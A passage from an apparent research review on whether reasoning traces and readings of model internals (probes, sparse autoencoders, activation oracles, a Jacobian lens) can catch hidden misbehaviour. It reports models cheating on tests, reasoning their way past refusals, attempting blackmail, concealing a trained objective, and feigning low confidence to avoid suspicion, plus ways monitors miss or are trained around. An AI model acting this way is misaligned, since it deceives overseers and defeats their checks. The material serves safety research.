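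CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

T is the number of tokens in the trace, pₖ is the probability of the answer after k tokens, and the sum runs from k = 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For example, a model might give its answer with probability 0.9 after a four-token trace. If the probability is only 0.1 after each of the first three tokens, the divergence from the final value is 0.53 bits each time, and CIR is 3 × 0.53 / 4, or about 0.40. If the probability is 0.9 from the first token on, CIR is zero because the rest of the trace didn't change it.

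Yu and colleagues measured CIR in Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Training made the model more accurate overall, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 and finished below 0.1 on 18. To test whether the traces were complete, they also deleted the answer from each one and asked a second model to work it out from what remained. Traces became less complete on 17 kinds of puzzle. When the task was to rearrange a matrix, the trace shrank to a vague plan while accuracy rose, apparently because the model had learned shortcuts. CIR and completeness rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

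Fine-tuning the model on a few good worked traces before the main training raised both measures, and so did adding the measures to the reward, with no loss of accuracy. Changing the reward this way does put training pressure on the trace, but it rewards the model for using its reasoning rather than for writing acceptable things. Experiments on puzzles can't show whether this would make a large model disclose its motives.

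In studies of arithmetic, models settle on an answer much later. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues found in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* that models compute the answers to multi-step sums as they write. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also stopped traces at many points and asked for an immediate answer, but it counted a model as committed only if every later answer was correct too. By that standard, models committed near the end of the trace. They could often answer correctly straight from the prompt but became less able to partway through, so an early correct answer did not show that a model had settled on it.

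*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that written steps keep affecting the answer until about step 5 of 6 in school maths problems. These results fit the argument from necessity, since a model that needs the trace for a calculation can't finish before writing the steps that calculation needs.

How a model reacts to an altered step also helps show how much it depends on the trace. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers replaced a correct step about mitochondria with a confident claim that the Golgi apparatus produces a cell's energy. A model might ignore the false claim, correct it openly, or accept it and give the wrong answer. Only the last reaction shows that the inserted step determined the answer. The paper concludes that task difficulty affects whether the trace matters. The placement of inserted text also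 affects how a model interprets it. Hao and colleagues inserted an instruction to leave someone off a list, and the model treated it as the user's wish when it was in the user's prompt but as its own decision when it was in the trace.

Tests of this kind are easy to get wrong. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that if the software always picks the most likely token, a model that resumes its own trace from any point will write the same ending. The unchanged answer is therefore not evidence that the model committed early.

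A second mistake, a token limit set too low, nearly reversed the conclusion of *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026). The study tested an open model on a problem about getting to a car wash, and the model tended to recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Reasoning at first seemed to reduce the error, with wrong answers in 45% to 95% of runs depending on the wording. But 31 traces had reached the 1,024-token limit before the model gave any answer. With a limit of 4,096, the range was 85% to 100%, and the apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared. One trace was careful and consistent, and mentioned how the car would get there, but never answered the question.

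### What reasoning training adds

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) that reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already had. If so, the model's old tendencies would probably survive the training, whereas they might matter less if training gave it largely new ways of thinking. The researchers took base models, which have had only pretraining, and added vectors to their activations that trigger particular reasoning steps, such as checking a result. They used a reasoning model to help choose when to add the vectors. This closed up to 91% of the gap in maths performance between the base and reasoning models, without changing any weights and while intervening on only 12% of tokens.

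Yu and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. On puzzles where Qwen2.5-3B made little use of its trace before training, it tended to make little use of it afterwards. When they trained the model to answer without a trace, it did about as well or better on the puzzles where reasoning had mattered least. The model seems to have learned to solve those puzzles without learning to reason about them.

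Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, assume that models already have both a quick and a deliberate style. They trained two small models to prefer one or the other, using 2,000 questions, each answered in both styles. The deliberate versions did better at arithmetic and the quick ones at common-sense questions. The experiment fits the view that training selects among existing abilities, but it doesn't test whether the models had those abilities beforehand.

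Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) gave a theoretical counterexample in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. They studied a one-layer transformer that has to follow a path through a network of points, which it can't do without writing intermediate steps. They proved that rewarding only the final answer can teach it to write those steps, given the right training data. Long reinforcement learning on hard problems might similarly produce abilities that a base model lacks, and Venhoff and colleagues' maths benchmarks wouldn't reveal this.

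These studies measured accuracy, so extending their findings from abilities to dispositions is also an inference. Tests of how models respond to harmful requests provide more direct evidence, which suggests that reasoning can change whether a model's existing tendency to help outweighs its existing tendency to refuse. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), models trained to reason on harmless material such as maths reasoned their way out of refusing, for instance by assuming that the user had a good motive. The training had made them more compliant in general, and their reasoning made the request seem less harmful. The style of reasoning can matter too. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) prompted eight models with sample traces that took shortcuts, such as relying on rules of thumb. Misalignment rose more than with control traces in six or seven of the eight, depending on the kind of shortcut.

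### Turning a disposition into a rule

The models in *Self-Jailbreaking* had learned to refuse without learning much about why, so nothing in their reasoning countered a convenient assumption about the user. Deliberative alignment tries to fix this by fine-tuning a model on traces that apply OpenAI's safety rules, so that it recalls the rules without being shown them. A second model, given the rules, selects the best traces for fine-tuning. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the rules scores the answers but doesn't see the traces.

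Under the causal test, the behaviour should now depend on the trace's content. If a researcher replaces the recalled rule and the model acts on the replacement, the model is reasoning from a rule. If it still refuses, the training has produced another disposition and a habit of quoting policy. The method could plausibly produce this habit because the second model selects the fine-tuning examples partly for how well their traces apply the rules.

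The main test of how far the method generalises is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained o3 to reason from principles against covert action, such as secretly withholding relevant information, and then tried it in 26 evaluations unlike its training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, so the training carried over to a wide range of new situations. But the trained model's traces also showed more awareness that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduces covert action. Some of the improvement may therefore come from o3 suspecting a test.

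*Self-Jailbreaking* offers more limited support, reporting that a minimal amount of training on safety reasoning greatly reduced the problem without harming the models' other reasoning. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case that models can learn to apply rules where a mere habit of refusing would fail. They give less reason to think that the older tendencies are gone, since a model might return to them if it stopped applying the rules.

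### When a disposition has to work through a plan

These results can be read more hopefully for trace monitoring. Most of the dispositions in these experiments needed only a short answer to take effect, such as an animal, a multiple-choice letter or a piece of bad advice. A disposition that leads to a disaster would probably have to steer a long plan, and the model would have to work that plan out somewhere, such as in its trace. If the invoice agent has a settled tendency to avoid blame, it may never write that it wants to avoid blame. But over a week of work, the tendency would show in which errors it investigates, which it puts off and whom it tells, so a monitor could stop a harmful step without knowing its cause.

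Yu and colleagues' results give this some support, because the trace mattered more to the answer on the puzzles where training had helped most. How often the traces of Olmo-7B and the GPT-OSS models mentioned cheating also roughly tracked how often the models cheated, although nobody had trained them to report it.

The effects are hard to recognise. The car-wash trace contained everything the model considered, but a reader could find the mistake only by asking the question that the model had left unanswered. In a long plan, a monitor would have to notice which of many possible questions never came up. Comparing many traces makes this easier, as in the hiring experiment with applicants' names. Olmo-32B is a harder case because its trace contained an honest attempt at the problem and the cheating appeared only in the code, which a monitor would also have had to read.

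Like the argument from necessity, the hopeful reading is most convincing for harm that takes many dependent steps. Even for such harm, it does little to help developers identify which disposition to train away, because several dispositions could produce the same plan.

| Disposition | What the trace contains | How much it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tests, in Olmo-7B and GPT-OSS (Golechha and colleagues) | Mentions of cheating that rise and fall with the cheating | Revealed |
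| Applying safety rules after deliberative alignment | The rule and how it applies, though the model may be quoting it out of habit | Revealed in part |
| Broad misalignment after narrow harmful training (Wang and colleagues; Chua and colleagues) | Sometimes a persona or a plan to deceive, sometimes a rationalisation | Revealed in part |
| Greater compliance after reasoning training (*Self-Jailbreaking*) | The excuse for helping, but not the increased tendency to comply | Revealed in part |
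| Recommending a walk to the car wash (*Committed Before Reasoning*) | Careful reasoning that never settles how the car gets there | Revealed in part |
| Cheating on tests, in some Olmo-32B runs (Golechha and colleagues) | An honest attempt at the problem | Omitted |
| Answers settled before the trace (Yu and colleagues) | Steps that barely affect the answer | Omitted |
| Preferences passed on through a teacher's traces (*Defence against the dark arts of distillation*) | Ordinary solutions, with patterns that people can't see | Omitted |

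## What probes and other readings of internals can establish

When Olmo-32B wrote out an honest attempt at a problem and then submitted a cheat, a monitor reading the trace had nothing to flag. The network still had to produce the cheat, so at some point its activations must have differed from those of an honest run. But that difference might reflect only the next few characters of code. Internals methods are worth having if the activations also contain something earlier or more general, such as a plan or a standing tendency to cheat.

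### From activations to an alarm

A linear probe gives the activations a score, w·h + b, and a logistic function turns the score into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a direction like the one in the company's first probe, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 on runs labelled as tampering and close to 0 on runs labelled as honest.

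Suppose this procedure gives w = (14, 0, −2) and b = −6.8 for the invoice agent. While the agent edits the test, its activations are (0.8, 0.3, 0.4), so the score is 14 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 − 6.8 = 3.6 and p is 0.97. An average honest run, with activations (0.2, 0.1, 0.5), scores −5, and p is 0.007.

The company still has to choose a threshold for the alarm, so it tries the probe on 1,000 new honest runs and 100 new tampering runs. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm goes off in 40 of the honest runs, a false-positive rate of 4%, and in 95 of the tampering runs. With a threshold of 0.9, the false-positive rate falls to 1%, but the alarm catches only 80 of the tampering runs. The invoice edit, which scored 0.97, sets off the alarm at both thresholds. That score isn't the probability that the agent tampered, because the probability also depends on how common tampering is, as it does with a trace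 monitor.

### Decoding, use and understanding

A probe that works on new runs shows that the activations contain information about tampering. Researchers often want to claim more, and each further claim needs its own evidence:

1. A researcher can decode the property from the activations. Accurate predictions on new examples are enough to show this.
2. The model uses the representation that the researcher decoded. To show this, the researcher has to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes.
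3. The researcher understands the computation that produces the behaviour. This means knowing what creates the representation, what acts on it and what else contributes, well enough to predict behaviour in new cases.

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, shows that a probe can detect a representation that the model's answer doesn't depend on. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and could decode the language from its activations whatever question they asked. They then replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

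It is much harder to show that we understand how a network computes something. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the same researchers found 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers, and confirmed by intervention that the calculation happened at those depths. These results still don't explain how the network doubled 21.

### Probes in production

Decoding alone can meet a company's needs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in Gemini. Security experts could label the training examples because whether a request is harmful does not depend on how the model represents it.

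The researchers tested the probes on kinds of input that training hadn't covered. The simplest probe averages its scores across all tokens, which fails when a short request sits inside a very long prompt. Suppose 100 suspicious tokens score 5 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is 0.2, which is above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is almost −1.

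Their preferred probe takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest average. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as the classifier.

| Error | Simple probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
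| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The better design solved the problem of length without training on long prompts, which would have been 22 times as expensive, but it barely helped against disguised attacks. Keeping the highest score can also cause false alarms, since a very long prompt gives a probe many chances to go wrong. One variant flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

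Kramár and colleagues also used a probe to classify the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, so a company could afford to run it on every request. However, the probe detects a property of the request, which isn't evidence about the model's deliberation or dispositions.

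### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to label than a cyberattack. A false statement is easy to recognise, but it is a lie only if the model represents it as false and isn't, say, playing a character. Researchers can get clear labels by telling a model to lie, but the probe may then learn to detect the instruction rather than the deception.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built several deception probes in 2025. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes the simplest, which needs almost no data. They asked a model "Are you being deceptive?" and used the difference between its activations for the answers "Yes" and "No" as the probe's direction. To score a response, they applied the probe to each token and combined the results. In their tests, the probe worked better with the direction reversed from what one would expect, which is a reason to doubt that the direction simply represents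 deception.

The stress test tried this probe and two others from the same team in cases where a model was playing a persona or where it was unclear what the model believed. The scores of the probe trained on role-play ranged from 0.39 to 0.94 across five tests, and those of the "Are you being deceptive?" probe from 0 to 0.96. Each probe did well on different tests, so a developer couldn't just pick the best one. In a companion post to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work a nice proof of concept, but reports significant conceptual problems with naive approaches to detecting deception.

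One approach is to design training data without the cues that misled earlier probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* proposes a probe trained on elementary facts about city locations, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, with answers that conflict with the model's instructions. This is sensible, but it can only remove cues that somebody has already found.

A deception probe reads a model's internal activity as the model writes. If it works, it can detect a lie as the model tells it, even if the model decided to lie without writing out that decision. It does not warn about a model that is telling the truth now but would lie in other circumstances.

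### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs somebody to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find a model's concepts without labels. It is a small network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few "features", chosen from a large dictionary that it learns:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the activations, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing h accurately and, in the standard version, penalises large values of f, so most f values end up at zero. Suppose a toy dictionary has one feature with direction (1, 0, 0.5) and another with direction (0, 1, 0). The invoice agent's activations are then exactly 0.8 of the first plus 0.3 of the second. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strong, and might call these two "failing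 test" and "invoice".

If the features were the concepts the model uses, a detector built from a few of them should ignore irrelevant cues and so work better on new inputs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors to recognize harmful intent in prompts, using 4,046 examples, and then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that weren't in the training data.

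Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A detector using about 20 features fit it and worked on similar examples, but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when the researchers gave them the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE lost information about harmful intent.

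The SAEs helped the team notice flaws in their data, such as prompts in one dataset ending in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods find such flaws about as well, and that adding SAEs to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results. These findings were part of why the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the inference. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly, detectors that use only a few features might still not generalise better. In his view, the experiment tested whether relying on a few concepts helps a classifier, and he didn't think there had been a strong reason to expect it would. A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent matters in practice, and that such a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the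 right concepts. Both points seem right. The experiment is good evidence against using SAEs as detectors and weaker evidence about whether they can help researchers form hypotheses.

A hypothesis based on a feature's name can be wrong, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used an SAE to study cases in which the model tried to hack the computer it was running on, and found features for security risks and unsafe code. Blocking these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them in thoughts such as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". The intervention showed that the features did affect the model's behavior, but in the opposite direction to what their names suggested.

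### Models that describe activations in words

Another group of methods trains a language model to translate activations into sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. In one demonstration, they fine-tuned a model to play Taboo, in which it has to make the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the goal and the secret word from the model's activations. The goal came from fine-tuning, so the oracle had detected a trained disposition, though it did so while the model was acting on it.

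It is hard to tell where an oracle's answer came from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Its answer would then reveal no more than a person could infer by reading the conversation, and that person might also guess "tree" from the hints. The paper proposes better training conversations and using activations from several layers and positions, but says the largest gains will probably come from a better basic training task.

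In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewarded the pair for accurate reconstruction, so nobody had to supply correct descriptions. By the researchers' measures, the descriptions became more informative during training. But a description could contain enough truth for a good reconstruction and still include a false detail, which might be the detail that matters in an audit.

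Readings of a model's internals are most convincing when behaviour confirms them. In Astral Codex Ten's account, Mythos Preview once came across the answers to a test by accident. According to an interpreter model that read its activations, it planned to give the correct answer with low confidence, because high confidence would "look suspicious". It then did so. The interpreter seems to have detected opaque deliberation as it happened. However, the interpreter is often a copy of the model it interprets, so its reports may be unreliable if the original is hiding something.

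### The Jacobian lens

Section headings aside, the experiments on Spanish passages and arithmetic used a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens.

 For each layer, Anthropic's researchers measured how a small change to the activations would affect the final layer at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts into a matrix J, which converts an activation list h into a probability for every token:

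lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the model's table for turning final activations into token scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging reduces the effect of associations that hold only in particular contexts. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a British text about the Napoleonic Wars, where "enemy" may make "France" more likely, though the two words have no general connection.

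Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to the thoughts people can describe and use deliberately, as opposed to the processing that adjusts their posture. The main evidence comes from swapping one representation for another. When Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new representation 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

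The researchers changed the content of a silent step, and the conclusion changed with it. This is close to the test for hidden deliberation that editing a trace can't provide. The researchers also built a probe for each silent step, and the part that the lens could read made up only 10–15% of the probe. Swapping that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it on 28%. A probe can therefore be accurate mainly because of information that has little effect on the answer.

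In a test that tempted Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" while the model was still reading the executive's emails. It also showed "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the representations of words like "fake" and "fictional" and ran the test 180 times. The model then wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 runs, up from none. Its suspicion had been one cause of its good behaviour, though it still declined in the other 167 runs.

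### Looking for a hidden objective

Laboratories want to find worrying dispositions in a model before it acts on them. To practise this, Marks and colleagues trained a model in 2025 that catered to biases it attributed to the automated graders used in training, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and concealed this objective from users. The researchers then tested whether teams of auditors could discover the objective, with or without access to the model's internals.

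Anthropic's researchers later applied the J-lens to this model. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words, even when the prompt asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared there on any prompt in a model trained without the objective. Because a multiplication question gives the model no opportunity to please a grader, this looks like a sign that the model has a standing disposition rather than that it is deliberating at that moment.

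A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks gave a similar result. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, readings of its internals showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" as it began to respond. These words were already present after training on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. Later safety training weakened the signal but did not remove it.

Both results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. An auditor who didn't would see "reward" in a list with "chat" and "assistant" and might pass over it. Both models had also learned their dispositions partly from material that described those dispositions. A model might have no words for a habit it learned by trial and error. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 broke lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the lens, but numbers did appear when it was asked for the length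 of a line and answered 46. Line breaking used the same information, but not in a form the lens could read.

Some dispositions do work through readable representations. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it, without interruptions, on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score in reporting the bug fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the representations of 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22. Training had created a tendency to consider honesty without writing about it, and the researchers could use the lens to read those unwritten considerations.

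There are also easier ways to find a model's objective than reading its internals. Marks has since acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning worked well in his team's audit. That helps a developer with access to the data, but not an outsider who has only the weights.

### What a clean reading leaves open

Suppose the company runs a probe, an SAE and the J-lens on the invoice agent and finds nothing. It can't tell how much these tools missed, because nobody has a list of everything the network represents. Researchers can make such a list only for artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered 9% of the features in data built from known features. The figure may not carry over to real models, but it shows that a decomposition can look useful and still miss most of the features.

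Google DeepMind's team accepts that interpretability is weak on completeness and precision, and looks for uses that require neither. If a model inserts a security flaw into some code, investigators need evidence about whether it was scheming or confused in that one case, not proof that it never schemes. Marks similarly argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate versions should already help. He sees much of its value in cases where no data can isolate the problem, such as distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what the user believes. One commenter doubted that such cases would arise if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

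These replies justify using internals to find problems, but they don't show that a clean result is evidence of safety. Anthropic's researchers decline to claim that monitoring with the J-lens would be sufficient. A well-practised bad habit might bypass the lens, as the line breaks did, and a plan might not show up clearly if no single word names its main idea.

Developers can also spoil these methods by training against them. If training penalises a model whenever a probe detects cheating, the model can learn to represent cheating in a different direction, much as a penalty on the trace can teach it to cheat without writing about it. The DeepMind team expects that enough training pressure would break any method of this kind. It is most hopeful about using modest pressure to nudge a model towards one solution rather than another, because at some point the alternative becomes easier to learn.

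None of the models in these experiments is known to reuse its layers, so the results may not hold for looped networks, which reportedly include Astra. A company could train a probe on the activations after each loop in the usual way. The J-lens would probably need a separate matrix for each loop, because much more computation follows layer 40 on the first loop than on the last. DeepMind's team calls models that reason in activations a high priority, but says it is unclear which of today's designs resemble the ones developers will eventually use.

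## When progress on one method raises the value of the other

If the next invoice agent does more of its reasoning in looped layers, less of that reasoning will appear in its trace and the company will depend more on the probe. A laboratory could respond by moving researchers from traces to internals, which makes sense if probes simply replace trace monitors, but less sense if researchers need good traces to build good probes.

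Two research programmes are complements if progress on one raises the value of additional work on the other, and substitutes if it lowers that value. Let V(t, i) be the value of t units of effort on traces and i units on internals. The programmes are complements where ∂²V/∂t∂i is positive and substitutes where it is negative.

Suppose the company's trace monitor misses 20% of tampering runs, its probe misses 30%, and the misses are independent. The company stops any run that either one flags, so 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of tampering gets through. Halving the trace monitor's miss rate would cut this to 3%. If researchers had already reduced the probe's miss rate to 10%, the same improvement would only cut the share that gets through from 2% to 1%. The two methods are therefore substitutes when they are used to detect the same misbehaviour, because progress on one makes progress on the other less valuable,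 though each still catches some runs that the other misses.

A safety requirement can reverse this. If the company will release the agent only when less than 2% of tampering gets through, halving one method's miss rate isn't enough, because 3% still gets through. Halving both lowers that to 1.5%, which meets the requirement. Research on one method can also make the other more valuable by supplying something it needs, such as labelled examples.

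### When both monitors miss the same run

The 6% figure depends on the misses being independent. If a and b are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

P(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1−a) × b(1−b))

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.16 × 0.21), or about 15%. Out of every 100 tampering runs, the trace monitor misses 20. An independent probe would catch 14 of those, but the correlated one catches only about 5.

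| Trace monitor misses | Probe misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0 | 6% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 15% |
| 20% | 15% | 0.5 | 10% |

In this example, removing the correlation helps more than halving the probe's miss rate. Research on where the two methods fail together can therefore be worth more than research that makes either one more accurate.

Misses can be correlated simply because some runs are harder to catch. Suppose half the tampering is blatant, and the trace monitor misses none of it while the probe misses 10%. The other half is subtle, and the trace monitor misses 40% of it while the probe misses 50%. The overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%. But even if the misses are independent within each half, 20% of the subtle runs get past both monitors. That is 10% of all tampering, compared with 6% if the misses were independent overall.

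Monitors that read the same text can miss almost exactly the same cases. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) gave the same traces to five monitors that used different judge models or prompts. In one setting, each monitor caught 14% to 20% of the cases in which an implicit nudge had changed a model's behaviour. If their misses had been independent, at least one monitor would have caught the nudge in 53% of cases or more. The actual figure was 21%, compared with 62% when the nudge was explicit. This is probably because most of the traces with implicit nudges contained little evidence of them, in which case a sixth monitor would hardly help.

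Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes internals methods as "decorrelated tools", meaning their weak points differ from those of other safety methods. That is plausible, but separate accuracy figures can't confirm it. Researchers would need to run a trace monitor and a probe on the same known cases and report how many both missed.

### Traces as labels for probes

Training a probe requires labelled runs, and a trace monitor could supply them with little effort. Suppose the invoice agent tampers in 100 of 1,000 runs, and its trace mentions the tampering in 60 of those 100. If the company labels runs by whether their traces mention tampering, the other 40 tampering runs go into the training data labelled as honest.

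The 40 mislabelled runs may do little harm, because they make up only about 4% of those labelled honest. If their activations resemble those of the other tampering runs, they raise the first number in the honest average from 0.20 to 0.23, still far below the 0.9 in the tampering average.

Silent tampering may look different inside the network. As the agent edits the test, attention brings information from the earlier trace into its activations, so the probe may learn to detect that the agent has written about changing the expected value. It would then miss the 40 silent runs, which the trace monitor also misses. If the company tests the probe on labels from the same source, it will count these misses as correct answers.

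Labels can come from sources other than the reasoning trace. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) ran hint experiments on three small models. They labelled a response as motivated reasoning if the hint had switched the model's answer to the hinted option, whatever the trace contained. This requires extra runs, but omissions in the trace don't affect the labels.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) labelled activations by how the model had been trained. It trained its monitor on activations from one model fine-tuned entirely on examples of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) and another fine-tuned on none, then tested the monitor on models trained on a mixture. These labels are easy to produce, but they apply to a whole model, so the monitor might learn to recognise the fine-tuning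 rather than the hacking.

For the invoice agent, the company can just check whether the expected value changed. Traces would still help the company find suspicious runs to check and discover kinds of tampering that nobody had thought of. In this way, progress on traces improves probes without limiting them to what the agent admits.

### Using internals to check a trace

Progress on internals can also make traces more useful by helping to show which sentences affected what the agent did. A long trace contains many that didn't, and a monitor's alarm is less informative when one of those triggers it.

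*Thought Anchors* (2025) finds the influential ones by resampling. The researchers have the model rewrite a sentence and continue from there many times, and keep the runs in which the new sentence has a different meaning. They then compare the final answers with those from runs that kept the original:

importance = D_KL[p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | original sentence)]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the invoice agent alters the test in 90% of runs with the original sentence and 30% with a different one, the original sentence's importance is about 1.5 bits. Sentences in which the model made a plan or expressed uncertainty, for instance by going back on an earlier step, were consistently more important than those in which it recalled facts or did calculations.

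Resampling also avoids a weakness in Yu and colleagues' method of forcing the model to answer early. If the answer depends on a sentence that always comes late in the trace, any answer forced before it will be poor, so an early plan that led to that sentence will seem not to matter.

This method uses only text, but it can help internals researchers choose the few steps worth studying. A researcher could leave an important sentence in place and stop later positions from attending to it, or change a representation that the sentence produced. If the agent's action then changes, the researcher has learned something about how the sentence influenced that action.

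Korbak and colleagues suggested checking whether internals methods also identify the words that a trace monitor treats as important. A mismatch would show where the monitor is relying on a plausible sentence that the model hardly used. DeepMind's team also thinks interpretability researchers could develop better measures of monitorability and find out what damages it. Both would make trace research more productive, so there is a strong case here for treating the two methods as complements. But the tools are immature, and the team warns that resampling often sends a trace in a completely different direction.

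### What combining methods has gained

Combined monitors already work well for detecting misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that looks for jailbreaks. A linear probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier. The researchers found that the probe and the classifier picked up complementary signals and together could be more robust than either alone. The full system cost about an eighth as much to run as an earlier two-stage version without probes. Kramár and colleagues saw a similar gain from combining a probe with a language model.

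These systems look for harmful requests and answers, which are usually evident from the text. Detecting lies is closer to the problem of detecting hidden reasoning. In July 2026, a team from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, entered a competition to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. The team measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would score 1.

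The team's best text-only detector, in which a smaller language model checked the suspect's claims, averaged 0.926. Adding information from the suspect's internals raised the average to 0.945, though for one model on the harder dataset the score fell from 0.923 to 0.905. Reading activations may have contributed little to the gain, because the main addition was asking the suspect whether its own reply had been honest and measuring the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The team used a probe only when the transcript included tool use and contained no claims that the smaller model could check.

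There was good reason to use the probe sparingly, because each of the five linear probes tested gave lies lower scores than honest answers on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Averaging such a probe with a good text monitor would make the monitor worse. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much accuracy an ideal monitor can gain by seeing activations as well as the trace. A real monitor, unlike an ideal one, can lose accuracy by seeing more, because it has to learn from limited data when to trust each signal.

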